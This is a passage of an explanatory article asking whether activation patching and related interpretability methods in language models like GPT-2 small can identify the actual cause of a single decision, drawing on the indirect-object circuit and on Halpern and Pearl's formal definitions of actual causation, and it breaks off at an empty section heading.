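# Can causal attribution inside neural networks identify the cause of a decision?

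## How researchers intervene inside a neural network

Causal attribution inside a neural network is the attempt to identify which of the network's internal parts produced a given output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks carry out their computations. The field's standard tool is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces part of a network's internal activity while the network runs and records how the output changes.

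GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, ranks "Mary" above "John" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers often use patching results to explain what inside a network caused a decision like this, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents patching as a route to "definitive causal claims". Whether a result supports such a claim depends on exactly what the researcher did to the network and how many inputs they tested.

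### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and its position, then passes this vector through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

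An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. At each position, it computes a query, compares it with a key from every position up to that point, and copies most from the positions where the two match best. Researchers say the head "attends to" those positions. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, without moving information between positions. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer. A component is any internal part that researchers can intervene on separately, such as a head or an MLP.

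No component overwrites the vector. Each reads the current total and adds its own output to it, and this running total is the residual stream. At the end of the last layer the stream at any position is therefore a plain sum:

final vector = token and position vector + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLPs

A head in an early layer can thus affect the answer directly, through its own term in the sum, and indirectly, by changing the input to every later component.

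The network converts the final vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts these into probabilities. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. If the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by d, "Mary" is e^d times as probable. This logit difference is the usual measure of effect. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured an average logit difference of 3.56 on sentences like the one about Mary and John. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

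The main reason to prefer logits to probabilities follows from the sum above. A component that writes to the residual stream adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, regardless of what the other components have done, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The amount is only roughly fixed because the network rescales the final vector before it computes the logits. By contrast, adding 2 to one logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, such as those that only favour names over other words.

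### Activation patching step by step

Patching needs two inputs. The original input is the one whose output the researcher wants to explain. The contrast input is a second text, similar in form, that lacks the feature of interest; here it might be "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", in which no name occurs twice. *PatchLens* (2026) sums up the procedure as two prompts and three runs:

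1. In the original run, the researcher feeds the network the original input and records the logit difference.
2. In the contrast run, she feeds it the contrast input and saves the activation of the component under study, that is, the numbers the component puts out.
3. In the patched run, she feeds it the original input again but overwrites the component's activation with the saved one. Everything earlier in the network proceeds as before. Everything later recomputes from the altered stream.

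Write x for the original input, x′ for the contrast input, C for the component and LD for the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The effect of C is then

effect of C = LD(x) − LD(x, with C set to its value on x′)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the score this way for a single component or a set of them, and for any numerical measure of the output. A positive score means that the component's actual activation pushed the output towards "Mary" more than the substitute did. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues identify the score as an indirect effect, a term from causal mediation statistics for the part of a cause's influence that passes through one intermediate variable. They trace its popularity in language-model research to 2020, when Vig and colleagues used it to score neurons and attention heads.

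Because later components recompute their outputs, the score combines a head's own term in the sum with the head's effects on those components. Wang and colleagues devised a variant, path patching, to separate the two. They replace one head's activation and hold all the other heads at their original values, so that the change can reach a chosen destination, such as the logits or the query of a particular later head, only directly or through MLPs. They then run the rest of the network from that destination. This let them work backwards from the answer, looking at each stage for the earlier heads that fed the ones they had already found.

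### Noising and denoising

Researchers call the procedure above, which inserts a contrast activation into the run on the original input, noising. In denoising, the researcher instead runs the contrast input and inserts an activation from the original run. Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. They warn that the two tests are not symmetric.

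Noising and denoising can identify different components, as two small circuits show. In the first, a component C becomes active only if both A and B are active. Noising either A or B switches C off, so noising identifies both. Denoising A alone has no effect, because B still has its contrast value. In the second circuit, either A or B is enough to activate C. Denoising either one switches C on, but noising only one changes nothing, because the other keeps C active. A researcher who ran only the noising experiment on this circuit would score A and B at zero, even though both were contributing to C's activation.

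Denoising can also miss earlier parts of a circuit, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high score for "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's saved activation already contains the result of everything that came before it, so restoring it restores the answer even though the head still has its contrast value. A successful denoising result therefore shows that the activation carries the needed information, but not how the information got there.

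"Sufficient" also means less here than in ordinary speech. *PatchLens* calls an activation causally sufficient "in the target context" when patching it in shifts the answer towards the inserted one. The qualification matters because the rest of the network supplied whatever else the answer needed.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution without regard to any particular alternative answer. The variants differ in what the researcher puts in its place.

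Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, so removing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and turned to mean ablation, which replaces the component's activation with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes the information that varies across the texts but keeps what they share. For example, if a head always outputs some name, its average still indicates "a name" but no longer which one.

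The choice of reference set therefore determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because their own test sentences all repeat a name and averaging over them would have preserved that fact. They averaged separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar intact.

Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one from another input, often drawn at random. For a single component, this is the same operation as noising. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes how researchers also use it on the connections between components. To cut the connection from component X to component Y, they subtract X's actual output from what Y reads and add X's output on the other input. Y then receives the substitute, while every other component still receives X's actual output. This works only because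 the residual stream is a sum. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend substitutes from real inputs over zeros and averages, partly because this tends to keep the network closer to states that occur in normal use. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the measure of effect or the way of corrupting the input could change which components appeared to matter.

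### Why a network looks like an ideal subject

An interpretability researcher can read every variable in a neural network, set any of them to any value, and run the same prompt again with everything else unchanged. Most other inquiries into causes have to infer what would have happened otherwise. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug cured one patient, for example, must reason from other patients. The researcher also doesn't have to guess which variables influence which, because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, she can treat the network's computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output.

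Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that, for one input, one contrast input and one component, a researcher can compute the causal effect exactly by running the network under each intervention. The result has no sampling error, and no hidden common cause can distort it.

In practice, the number of possible interventions limits what researchers can test. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, count 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. According to Méloux and colleagues, exact scoring takes two runs per connection per prompt, so scoring GPT-2 small on a thousand prompts would take about 65 million runs. Many researchers therefore estimate the scores from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes, and accept some error.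 Combinations require far more tests. Wu and Barez stress that changing two connections together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of changing each alone, so individual scores are not enough to predict the combined effect. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10^43 subsets, which is too many to test.

There is also a conceptual difficulty that faster computers would not remove. A researcher with perfect access to a network could find out what would happen under any intervention she named, but she would still have to work out which interventions bear on the claim that a head caused the answer.

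### The indirect object task and its circuit

Much of the evidence on this question comes from sentences like the one about Mary and John. In this task, which Wang and colleagues called indirect object identification (IOI), the network must complete the sentence with the name of the person who receives the object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

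They explained this performance with a circuit, a subset of the network's components that carries out a particular behaviour. The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. It contains 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | They copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went". |
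| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John" they attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before, and where. |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | They produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads left at "went". |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | They carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" (the S stands for subject). |
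| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | They attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit. |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | They lower the logit of the name they attend to, and so work against the right answer. |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | They take over the copying of "Mary" if a researcher disables the name movers. |

Wang and colleagues used patching to test whether the S-inhibition heads transmit the identity of the repeated name or the position where it first occurred. They replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from altered sentences. With no change, the average logit difference was 3.55. It fell to 1.77 when the inserted outputs carried the wrong name but the right position. With the right name but the wrong position, it fell to −0.99, which means the network now gave "John" the higher score on average.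 With both wrong, it fell to −3.16, almost a complete reversal. The heads evidently transmit both pieces of information, and position has the larger effect.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their account. They did not intervene on the MLPs in these experiments, though they report that GPT-2 small cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the logit difference, again averaged over many sentences, was 87% of the full network's.

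### Average effects and single decisions

The claim that head 9.9 matters for this task describes a tendency across many sentences, so it can be true even if the head didn't cause the answer in a particular run. This can happen even if the head behaves identically every time, because the logit difference is a matter of degree but the answer is all or nothing. If noising a head lowers the logit difference on some prompt from 3.5 to 1.5, the head had a large effect on the score, but the network would still have ranked "Mary" first without it.

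Most published scores support only the claim about tendencies, because they are averages over many inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged their path-patching effects over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Wu and Barez write the standard score of a connection as a mean over a dataset of queries. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) computes an effect for each head on each prompt and then averages across datasets. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answers, also averages over all its samples. Researchers have good reason to average, since early work that examined one sample at a time gave little insight into how a network handles a task as a whole, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher note in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026).

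But the average effect may not match the effect on any single prompt. For example, a head with an effect of 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest has an average effect of 1. Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for single inputs in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's scores was often close to half their mean. If such scores followed a bell curve, about one prompt in six would show less than half the average effect.

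Some of the spread follows a pattern. Wu, Tonin and Cevher traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that GPT-2 small's circuits for the IOI task divide by the order of the names. Head 9.9 appears in both versions but receives markedly different signals. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack", the head responds to a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as marking the second item in a pair. That signal doesn't help when the right name comes first, as with Mary and John, so the head relies on more general cues about repetition and parallel structure.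 Averaging head 9.9's behavior over both kinds of sentence hides this difference.

Averages can also hide failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso compared the output of the IOI circuit with that of the full network on a million pairs of original and contrast inputs. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The mean was 5.15 and the worst case was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the two researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active in sentences about romantic objects. Anyone who used the published circuit to explain the network's answer in one of those cases would probably be describing the wrong components.

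Wu, Tonin and Cevher attribute some of this variation to how circuits are scored. The usual score divides the change in the circuit's output between the contrast input and the original by the change in the full network's output. On prompts where the full network's output barely changes, this ratio can become extreme even if nothing is wrong with the circuit. This is a fair defence of circuits against extreme ratios. It is weaker against the results of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who did not use a ratio, and it does not address the finding that a connection's own effect varies from prompt to prompt.

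Someone who has to account for a decision needs to explain that particular case. Wu and Barez give the example of a medical question about a 35-year-old man with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, whose legs hurt more when they bear weight. A model picks avascular necrosis of the femoral head, the death of bone tissue at the hip, with a probability of 81%. A circuit for medical questions in general would not explain this answer, so Wu and Barez look for a circuit for the single query. In their illustration, that circuit alone gives the same answer with a probability of 56%. Across questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, circuits with 1.3% of the connections recovered on average about 60% of the model's behaviour on a question. This is evidence that a small part of the network can largely reproduce an answer, but it does not establish whether each component in that part was a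 cause of the answer.

A component's effect is easier to measure in a single case than on average, because for one prompt and one contrast input it is an exact number. But that number is difficult to interpret. Suppose a network received input x and gave answer y, and component C had activation c in that run. A researcher replaces c with another value, perhaps while holding some other components fixed, and records what happens to the answer. Under what conditions does her result show that C having activation c was a cause of the network answering y in that run?

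## What makes something the actual cause of an outcome

Philosophers and computer scientists use the term "actual causation" for what caused a particular outcome. "David's 30 years of smoking gave him cancer" is a claim about actual causation, whereas "smoking causes cancer" describes a general tendency and would remain true if something else had caused David's cancer. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a definition of actual cause that several later authors have adopted. It repairs a much older test, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it.

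### Structural equations and the but-for test

Any such test needs a precise account of what would have happened otherwise. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, use structural equations for this. The modeller describes a situation with variables and writes an equation for each variable that depends on others. Suppose that Suzy and Billy may each throw a rock at a bottle, and that neither ever misses. Three variables are enough, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters). The equation for the bottle is

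BS = max(ST, BT)

so the bottle shatters if at least one of them throws. Whatever leads the two to throw lies outside the model, among the background conditions that modellers call the context. Once they have fixed the context, the equations settle the value of every variable, provided that no variable influences itself through a loop.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) explains that the equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, so the right side determines the left side and not the other way round. To find out what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown, the modeller intervenes by replacing the equation for ST with ST = 0, leaving everything else unchanged, and solving the equations again. Intervening to set BS to 1, as if someone had smashed the bottle with a hammer, would change neither ST nor BT.

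The equations describe the effects of possible interventions. They do not specify what caused an actual event, so a definition of "cause" can use them without being circular.

An event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and there is some other value x′ such that the outcome would not have occurred had X been x′. Courts use this test in injury cases, and Halpern traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". If only Suzy throws, her throw is a but-for cause, because setting ST to 0 leaves the bottle whole. An outcome can also have several but-for causes. If the bottle is so thick that breaking it takes two rocks, the equation becomes BS = min(ST, BT), and each throw is a but-for cause.

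A modeller needs only one suitable alternative value to show that an event passes the test, but has to try every alternative before concluding that it fails. Suppose Suzy could throw hard, throw gently or not throw, and either kind of throw breaks the bottle. Someone who compared a hard throw only with a gentle one would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that her throw didn't matter.

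### Two rocks and one bottle

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when there is more than one potential cause. Suppose both rocks hit the bottle at the same instant and either would have broken it, a case of overdetermination. With ST = 0, the equation gives max(0, 1) = 1, so the bottle still shatters. The same is true if Billy's throw is set to 0 instead. Neither throw is a but-for cause, even though the rocks broke the bottle.

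In a second version, from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy's rock arrives slightly earlier and shatters the bottle, and Billy's rock passes through the space where the bottle had been. This is called preemption because Suzy's throw broke the bottle and stopped Billy's from breaking it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the test. Billy's throw fails it too, so the test doesn't distinguish the throw that broke the bottle from the one that didn't.

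The philosopher David Lewis proposed a repair in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes his theory as the best known and most thoroughly elaborated of its type. Lewis said that one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. He counted an event as a cause of an outcome if a chain of events connects the two and each event in the chain depends on the one before, even if the outcome would have happened without the initial event.

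Lewis's theory handles some cases of preemption. Suppose Billy will throw his rock at the bottle only if Suzy doesn't throw hers. She throws, and he puts his rock down. The shattering doesn't depend on her throw, because Billy would have thrown if she hadn't. But it does depend on her rock being in the air halfway to the bottle, because if the rock had vanished at that point, Billy would already have put his own down. The rock's being there depends in turn on her throw. These two steps form a chain from Suzy's throw to the broken bottle, so the theory counts her throw as a cause.

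The repair fails when Billy also throws and his rock is just behind Suzy's. Wherever her rock is removed along its path, his will still break the bottle, so the last link of the chain is always missing. Chains don't help with simultaneous hits either, for the same reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts about preemption later led Lewis to revise the theory radically. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a further objection, that a chain of causes may connect two events even though the first did not cause the last.

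### Halpern's definition

To argue that Suzy broke the bottle, someone would point out that her rock hit it and Billy's didn't. Halpern built the 2015 definition on this observation. When the modeller imagines that a suspected cause was absent, she may hold other facts as they actually were, even if its absence would have changed them.

Let X stand for one or more variables, x for their actual values and φ for the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

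- AC1 (factuality): X = x and φ both actually occurred.
- AC2 (the modified but-for test): there is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, with actual values w, and there are alternative values x′ for X, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, if X had been x′ while W stayed as it actually was, φ would not have occurred.
- AC3 (minimality): no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

The variables in W are called the witness. AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused a forest fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause. When a cause consists of several variables, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

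The first case is the simultaneous hits, where BS = max(ST, BT) and both throws equal 1. To test Suzy's throw alone, the modeller sets ST to 0. The only other fact she could hold fixed is Billy's throw, but BT stays at 1 whether or not she holds it, so the bottle still shatters and ST = 1 fails AC2. By symmetry, so does BT = 1. Setting both throws to 0 leaves the bottle whole, so the pair meets AC2 with an empty witness. The pair is also minimal, because neither throw meets AC2 alone. The actual cause is therefore the two throws together, and each throw is only part of it.

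The equation for simultaneous hits treats Suzy and Billy alike, so it can't represent the fact that Suzy's rock arrived first. Halpern and Pearl add two variables: SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle). The equations become

SH = ST
BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise 0
BS = max(SH, BH)

The table gives the solutions under four settings.

| Setting | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
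|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw; BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the plain but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails. In the third row, the modeller also holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and the bottle stays intact. Suzy's throw is therefore an actual cause, with BH as the witness. Billy's throw has no such witness, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever Billy does. His throw is not part of a larger cause either. Changing both throws would keep the bottle intact, but Suzy's throw is already a cause on its own, so the pair fails AC3.

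Halpern concludes from this example that a model can show which of two events was the cause in a case of preemption only if it contains a variable whose value would have differed had the other event been the cause. Lawyers look for the same kind of evidence. If two people fired at a victim from opposite sides, the side where the bullet entered shows who killed him.

This definition differs from Lewis's theory because it allows facts to be held fixed, not because it uses interventions. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the 2015 definition has an equivalent that uses Lewis-style conditionals, which compare possible situations by their similarity to the actual one.

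### What a but-for result establishes

Halpern proves that any single event that passes the but-for test is an actual cause. It meets AC2 with W empty, since removing the event removes the outcome without holding any other variables fixed. It meets AC3 because a single variable has no smaller part that could meet AC2 on its own. The result also holds for the earlier versions of the definition, so someone with a positive but-for result doesn't have to choose between versions.

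A negative result on the but-for test is much less informative. Suzy's throw fails the test in both versions of the story, in the first because it is half of a joint cause and in the second because Billy's throw is a backup. Billy's throw fails in the second version because it had nothing to do with the shattering. The test can't distinguish these situations. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama et al., 2026) relies on the same asymmetry to find the code responsible for a failed software test. If altering a piece of code changes how the software test fails, that code has a causal link to the failure, but when none of the alterations tried has an effect, some combination of alterations might still have one.

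The guarantee doesn't always hold for groups. Suppose an investigator in the preemption case finds that removing both throws saves the bottle, but removing either one alone doesn't. The two throws then form a minimal group under the but-for test. Yet the pair isn't an actual cause, because Suzy's throw meets AC2 by itself once the investigator holds BH fixed. A group that passes the but-for test is an actual cause only if none of its smaller parts meets AC2 with any witness. The investigator would have to search through witnesses to establish this, which can take a great deal of computation in large systems.

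### The 2005 definition and the NESS test

Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition also lets the modeller set the variables in W to values they did not actually have. For the simultaneous hits, she can suppose that Billy doesn't throw, in which case the bottle shatters if and only if Suzy throws. The same reasoning applies to Billy, so each throw is a full cause. Many people would find this more natural than calling each throw part of a cause. But the 2005 definition doesn't distinguish this case from one where both rocks are needed to break the bottle. The 2015 definition does, because it treats each throw as a full cause if both are needed and only part of a cause if either would be enough.

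This extra freedom must be limited. Otherwise, Billy's throw would also count as a cause in the preemption case, because the outcome would depend on it if Suzy didn't throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore added a sufficiency condition. With the suspected cause in place and W at its new values, the outcome must still occur even if the modeller resets any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle doesn't break if Suzy doesn't throw, Billy throws, and the modeller resets BH to its actual value of 0.

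Under the 2001 wording of this condition, a man who loaded a gun that nobody fired could count as a cause of a prisoner's death from someone else's bullet. The 2005 wording fixed that but still gives odd results. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Only the 17 people who voted for A are causes of the victory. Now add a candidate C, for whom nobody votes. Under the 2005 definition, B's two voters become causes of A's victory, because we can imagine eight of A's supporters switching to C, which leaves A with nine votes and C with eight. If one of B's voters then also chose C, A would only tie. Under the 2015 definition, we can't assume those eight switches as background, so B's voters are not causes.

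Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both earlier ones, so the newest definition is the strictest. The earlier definitions are still in use. In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) work out the causes of engineering failures under all three.

Legal scholars have an alternative, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which Richard Wright developed from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An event is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. The test works well for simultaneous hits. Suzy's throw was sufficient by itself, and removing it from that set leaves an empty set, which is not sufficient, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is a cause by the same reasoning.

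Preemption is harder for the NESS test, as one of Wright's own cases shows. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Drinking poisoned tea seems sufficient for death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright replied that the sufficient set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, which she was not. Halpern objects that the set is sufficient without this condition, because anyone who has drunk the tea will either be alive when the poison takes effect and die of it, or already be dead. The difficulty arises because Wright never formally defines "sufficient". In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) gives a definition in the spirit of the NESS test and shows that it agrees with Halpern and Pearl's definition under conditions that hold for all of their examples. This suggests that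 applying the NESS test to difficult cases requires something like structural equations.

### Degrees of responsibility

All these definitions give yes-or-no answers. In an election that ends 11–0, each of the eleven votes seems to matter less than each winning vote in a 6–5 result, although no definition of cause alone measures the difference. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a scale from 0 to 1 for this purpose. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use a form of it that suits the 2015 definition:

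degree of responsibility = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of variables in the cause and |W| the number of variables held fixed. If an event belongs to several causes, or a cause has several witnesses, the smallest total applies. An event that is part of no cause has degree 0.

In the 6–5 election, changing any one winning vote changes the result, so each winning vote has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election, six votes must change to change the result, so each of the eleven has a degree of 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the first election and 11/6 in the second, so they are not shares of a whole.

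When the rocks arrive together, the cause contains two variables and needs no witness, so each throw has a degree of 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2. When Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw is the only variable in the cause and BH is the witness, so her throw has a degree of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and Billy's has a degree of 0. Suzy's throw has the same degree in both cases, so that number alone doesn't show whether she shares the cause with Billy.

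Other versions of the formula give other numbers. Chockler and Halpern originally used 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the event. Holding BH at its actual value doesn't count as a change, so Suzy's degree in the preemption case rises to 1. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) points out that this formula assumed every cause is a single event, so it had to be adapted once definitions allowed joint causes. Navaratnarajah and colleagues use 1/|X|, in models with no intermediate variables to hold fixed. Halpern calls the original formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions other versions, including one that falls exponentially, as 1/2^k, and some that weight some variables more than others.

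### The half dose and the full dose

*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) presents a case in which the 2015 definition seems to miss a cause. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full lethal dose, and he dies. Each could have given any amount, including none.

Julie's act is a but-for cause of Bob's death, since without it he would have received only half a dose. Jane's act is not, because Julie's dose was enough to kill him. Jane's act is not part of a joint cause either, because Julie's act is a cause by itself and AC3 therefore rules out the pair. Jane's degree of responsibility is 0, even though she gave Bob poison and he died of poisoning.

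Now suppose that the least Julie could have given was half a dose. If she had given that, Bob would still have received two halves and died. Saving him requires changing both women's acts, so Jane's act is now part of a joint cause. Dyrkolbotn asks why Jane's status should depend on an option that Julie had and did not use, when both women acted exactly as before. The size of Jane's dose doesn't determine her status either. She is not a cause if she gives 99% of a lethal dose and Julie gives a full one, but she is a cause if she gives 1% and Julie gives 99%.

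Halpern discusses a similar case in which two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only the larger polluter is a cause. Halpern admits that the right answer is unclear and that courts would normally treat the smaller polluter as a contributor. He replies that degrees of blame can make up for the omission. If it was uncertain beforehand how much the larger company would dump, the smaller one took some risk of making the difference, so it deserves some blame. Halpern also argues that a variable's range should reflect what the agent could really have done, so a factory that can only be switched on or off needs a different model from one that can release any amount.

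Neither reply fully answers Dyrkolbotn's objection. Blame depends on what someone might reasonably have expected, while the objection is about what the poison did. And even if Julie's options are listed accurately, whether Jane counts as a cause still depends on them. Dyrkolbotn proposes reading "cause" as "contribution", so that Jane's act counts whatever the dose. The 2005 definition comes closer to that reading because it counts Jane's act if one may suppose that Julie gave half a dose, but it also allows odd results like the one in the election with a third candidate. The most defensible position is probably that "made the difference" and "contributed" are separate claims, and that the 2015 definition is about making the difference.

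### The same equations with different verdicts

The other major objection applies to every definition that relies on equations alone. It comes from a story in which an assassin has poison but decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival, since there was no poison for it to counter. In *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007), Hitchcock adapted the case from an example by Eric Hiddleston, and Hall raised a similar one that year.

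Write N = 1 if there is no poison, A = 1 if there is an antidote and VS = 1 if the victim survives. The victim survives if at least one of the first two holds:

VS = max(N, A)

This is the equation for the simultaneous rocks with different letters, and every variable is again 1. Any definition based only on equations and values must therefore give the antidote the same causal status as Suzy's throw. But Suzy's rock helped break the bottle, while the antidote did nothing. Philosophers call this the isomorphism problem because the two models have the same structure.

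The antidote is a cause of the survival under the 2005 definition, but under the 2015 definition it is only part of a joint cause, together with the absence of poison. Halpern finds this "not so unreasonable", because the victim would have died if there had been poison and no antidote.

A more ambitious reply adds information that the equations leave out. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock start from psychological evidence that people's causal judgments depend on what they regard as normal. They add a ranking of possible situations to each model, based on how normal the situations are, though some pairs may be unranked. An altered situation can then show that something was a cause only if the situation is at least as normal as what actually happened.

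In the coffee story, there is normally no poison and no antidote. The actual situation departs from this by including an antidote, while the altered situation has poison but no antidote. Neither is more normal than the other, so the altered situation doesn't qualify and the antidote is not even part of a cause. In the rock story, normally nobody throws anything at the bottle. The altered situation, in which neither Suzy nor Billy throws, is more normal than the actual one, so it qualifies. The two stories have identical equations, so the different verdicts come from the normality ranking.

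Halpern concedes that a ranking could make any claim of causation false, so a modeller might choose one to get the verdict she wants. The defence is that norms are not arbitrary, because they come from how often things happen, from moral rules and conventions, and in law from statutes and contracts. People can therefore argue about whether a ranking is right, but two people who agree on every physical fact may still disagree about the cause because they disagree about what is normal.

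A variant of the coffee story creates a harder problem. This time the assassin wants to make the bodyguard look good, and poisons the coffee only because the antidote is already there. The equations are now

N = 1 − A
VS = max(N, A)

If the modeller holds the poison fixed and removes the antidote, the victim dies. The 2015 definition therefore counts the antidote as a full cause of survival, even though the antidote led to the poisoning, the only threat it countered. Halpern replies that a situation in which the assassin uses poison with no antidote present contradicts the story and is much less normal than what happened.

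But this model has the same structure as preemption. If Billy's throw is treated as part of the background and Suzy's throw is merged with her hit, the equations for the bottle become BH = 1 − ST and BS = max(BH, ST). The altered situation that makes Suzy's throw a cause also contradicts its story, because Billy, who never misses, throws at an intact bottle and doesn't hit it. The definition was meant to make Suzy's throw a cause by itself, but if a modeller excluded that situation as abnormal, the two throws would be a joint cause instead. Someone could answer that accurate throwers do sometimes miss, while this assassin would have no reason to poison the coffee without an antidote. That distinction is reasonable, but it comes from knowledge about throwing and motives, not from the definition.

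Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that some sequences of decisions produce counterintuitive causes even after one takes normality into account. They trace the problem to definitions that neglect the conditions under which each agent chooses its actions. The problem also arises outside the examples philosophers have constructed, as they found by simulating the card game Goofspiel. In most of the games with 12 actions in total, the 2015 definition violated their requirement about these conditions for two or more actions, and the but-for test violated it for three or more.

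### The choice of variables

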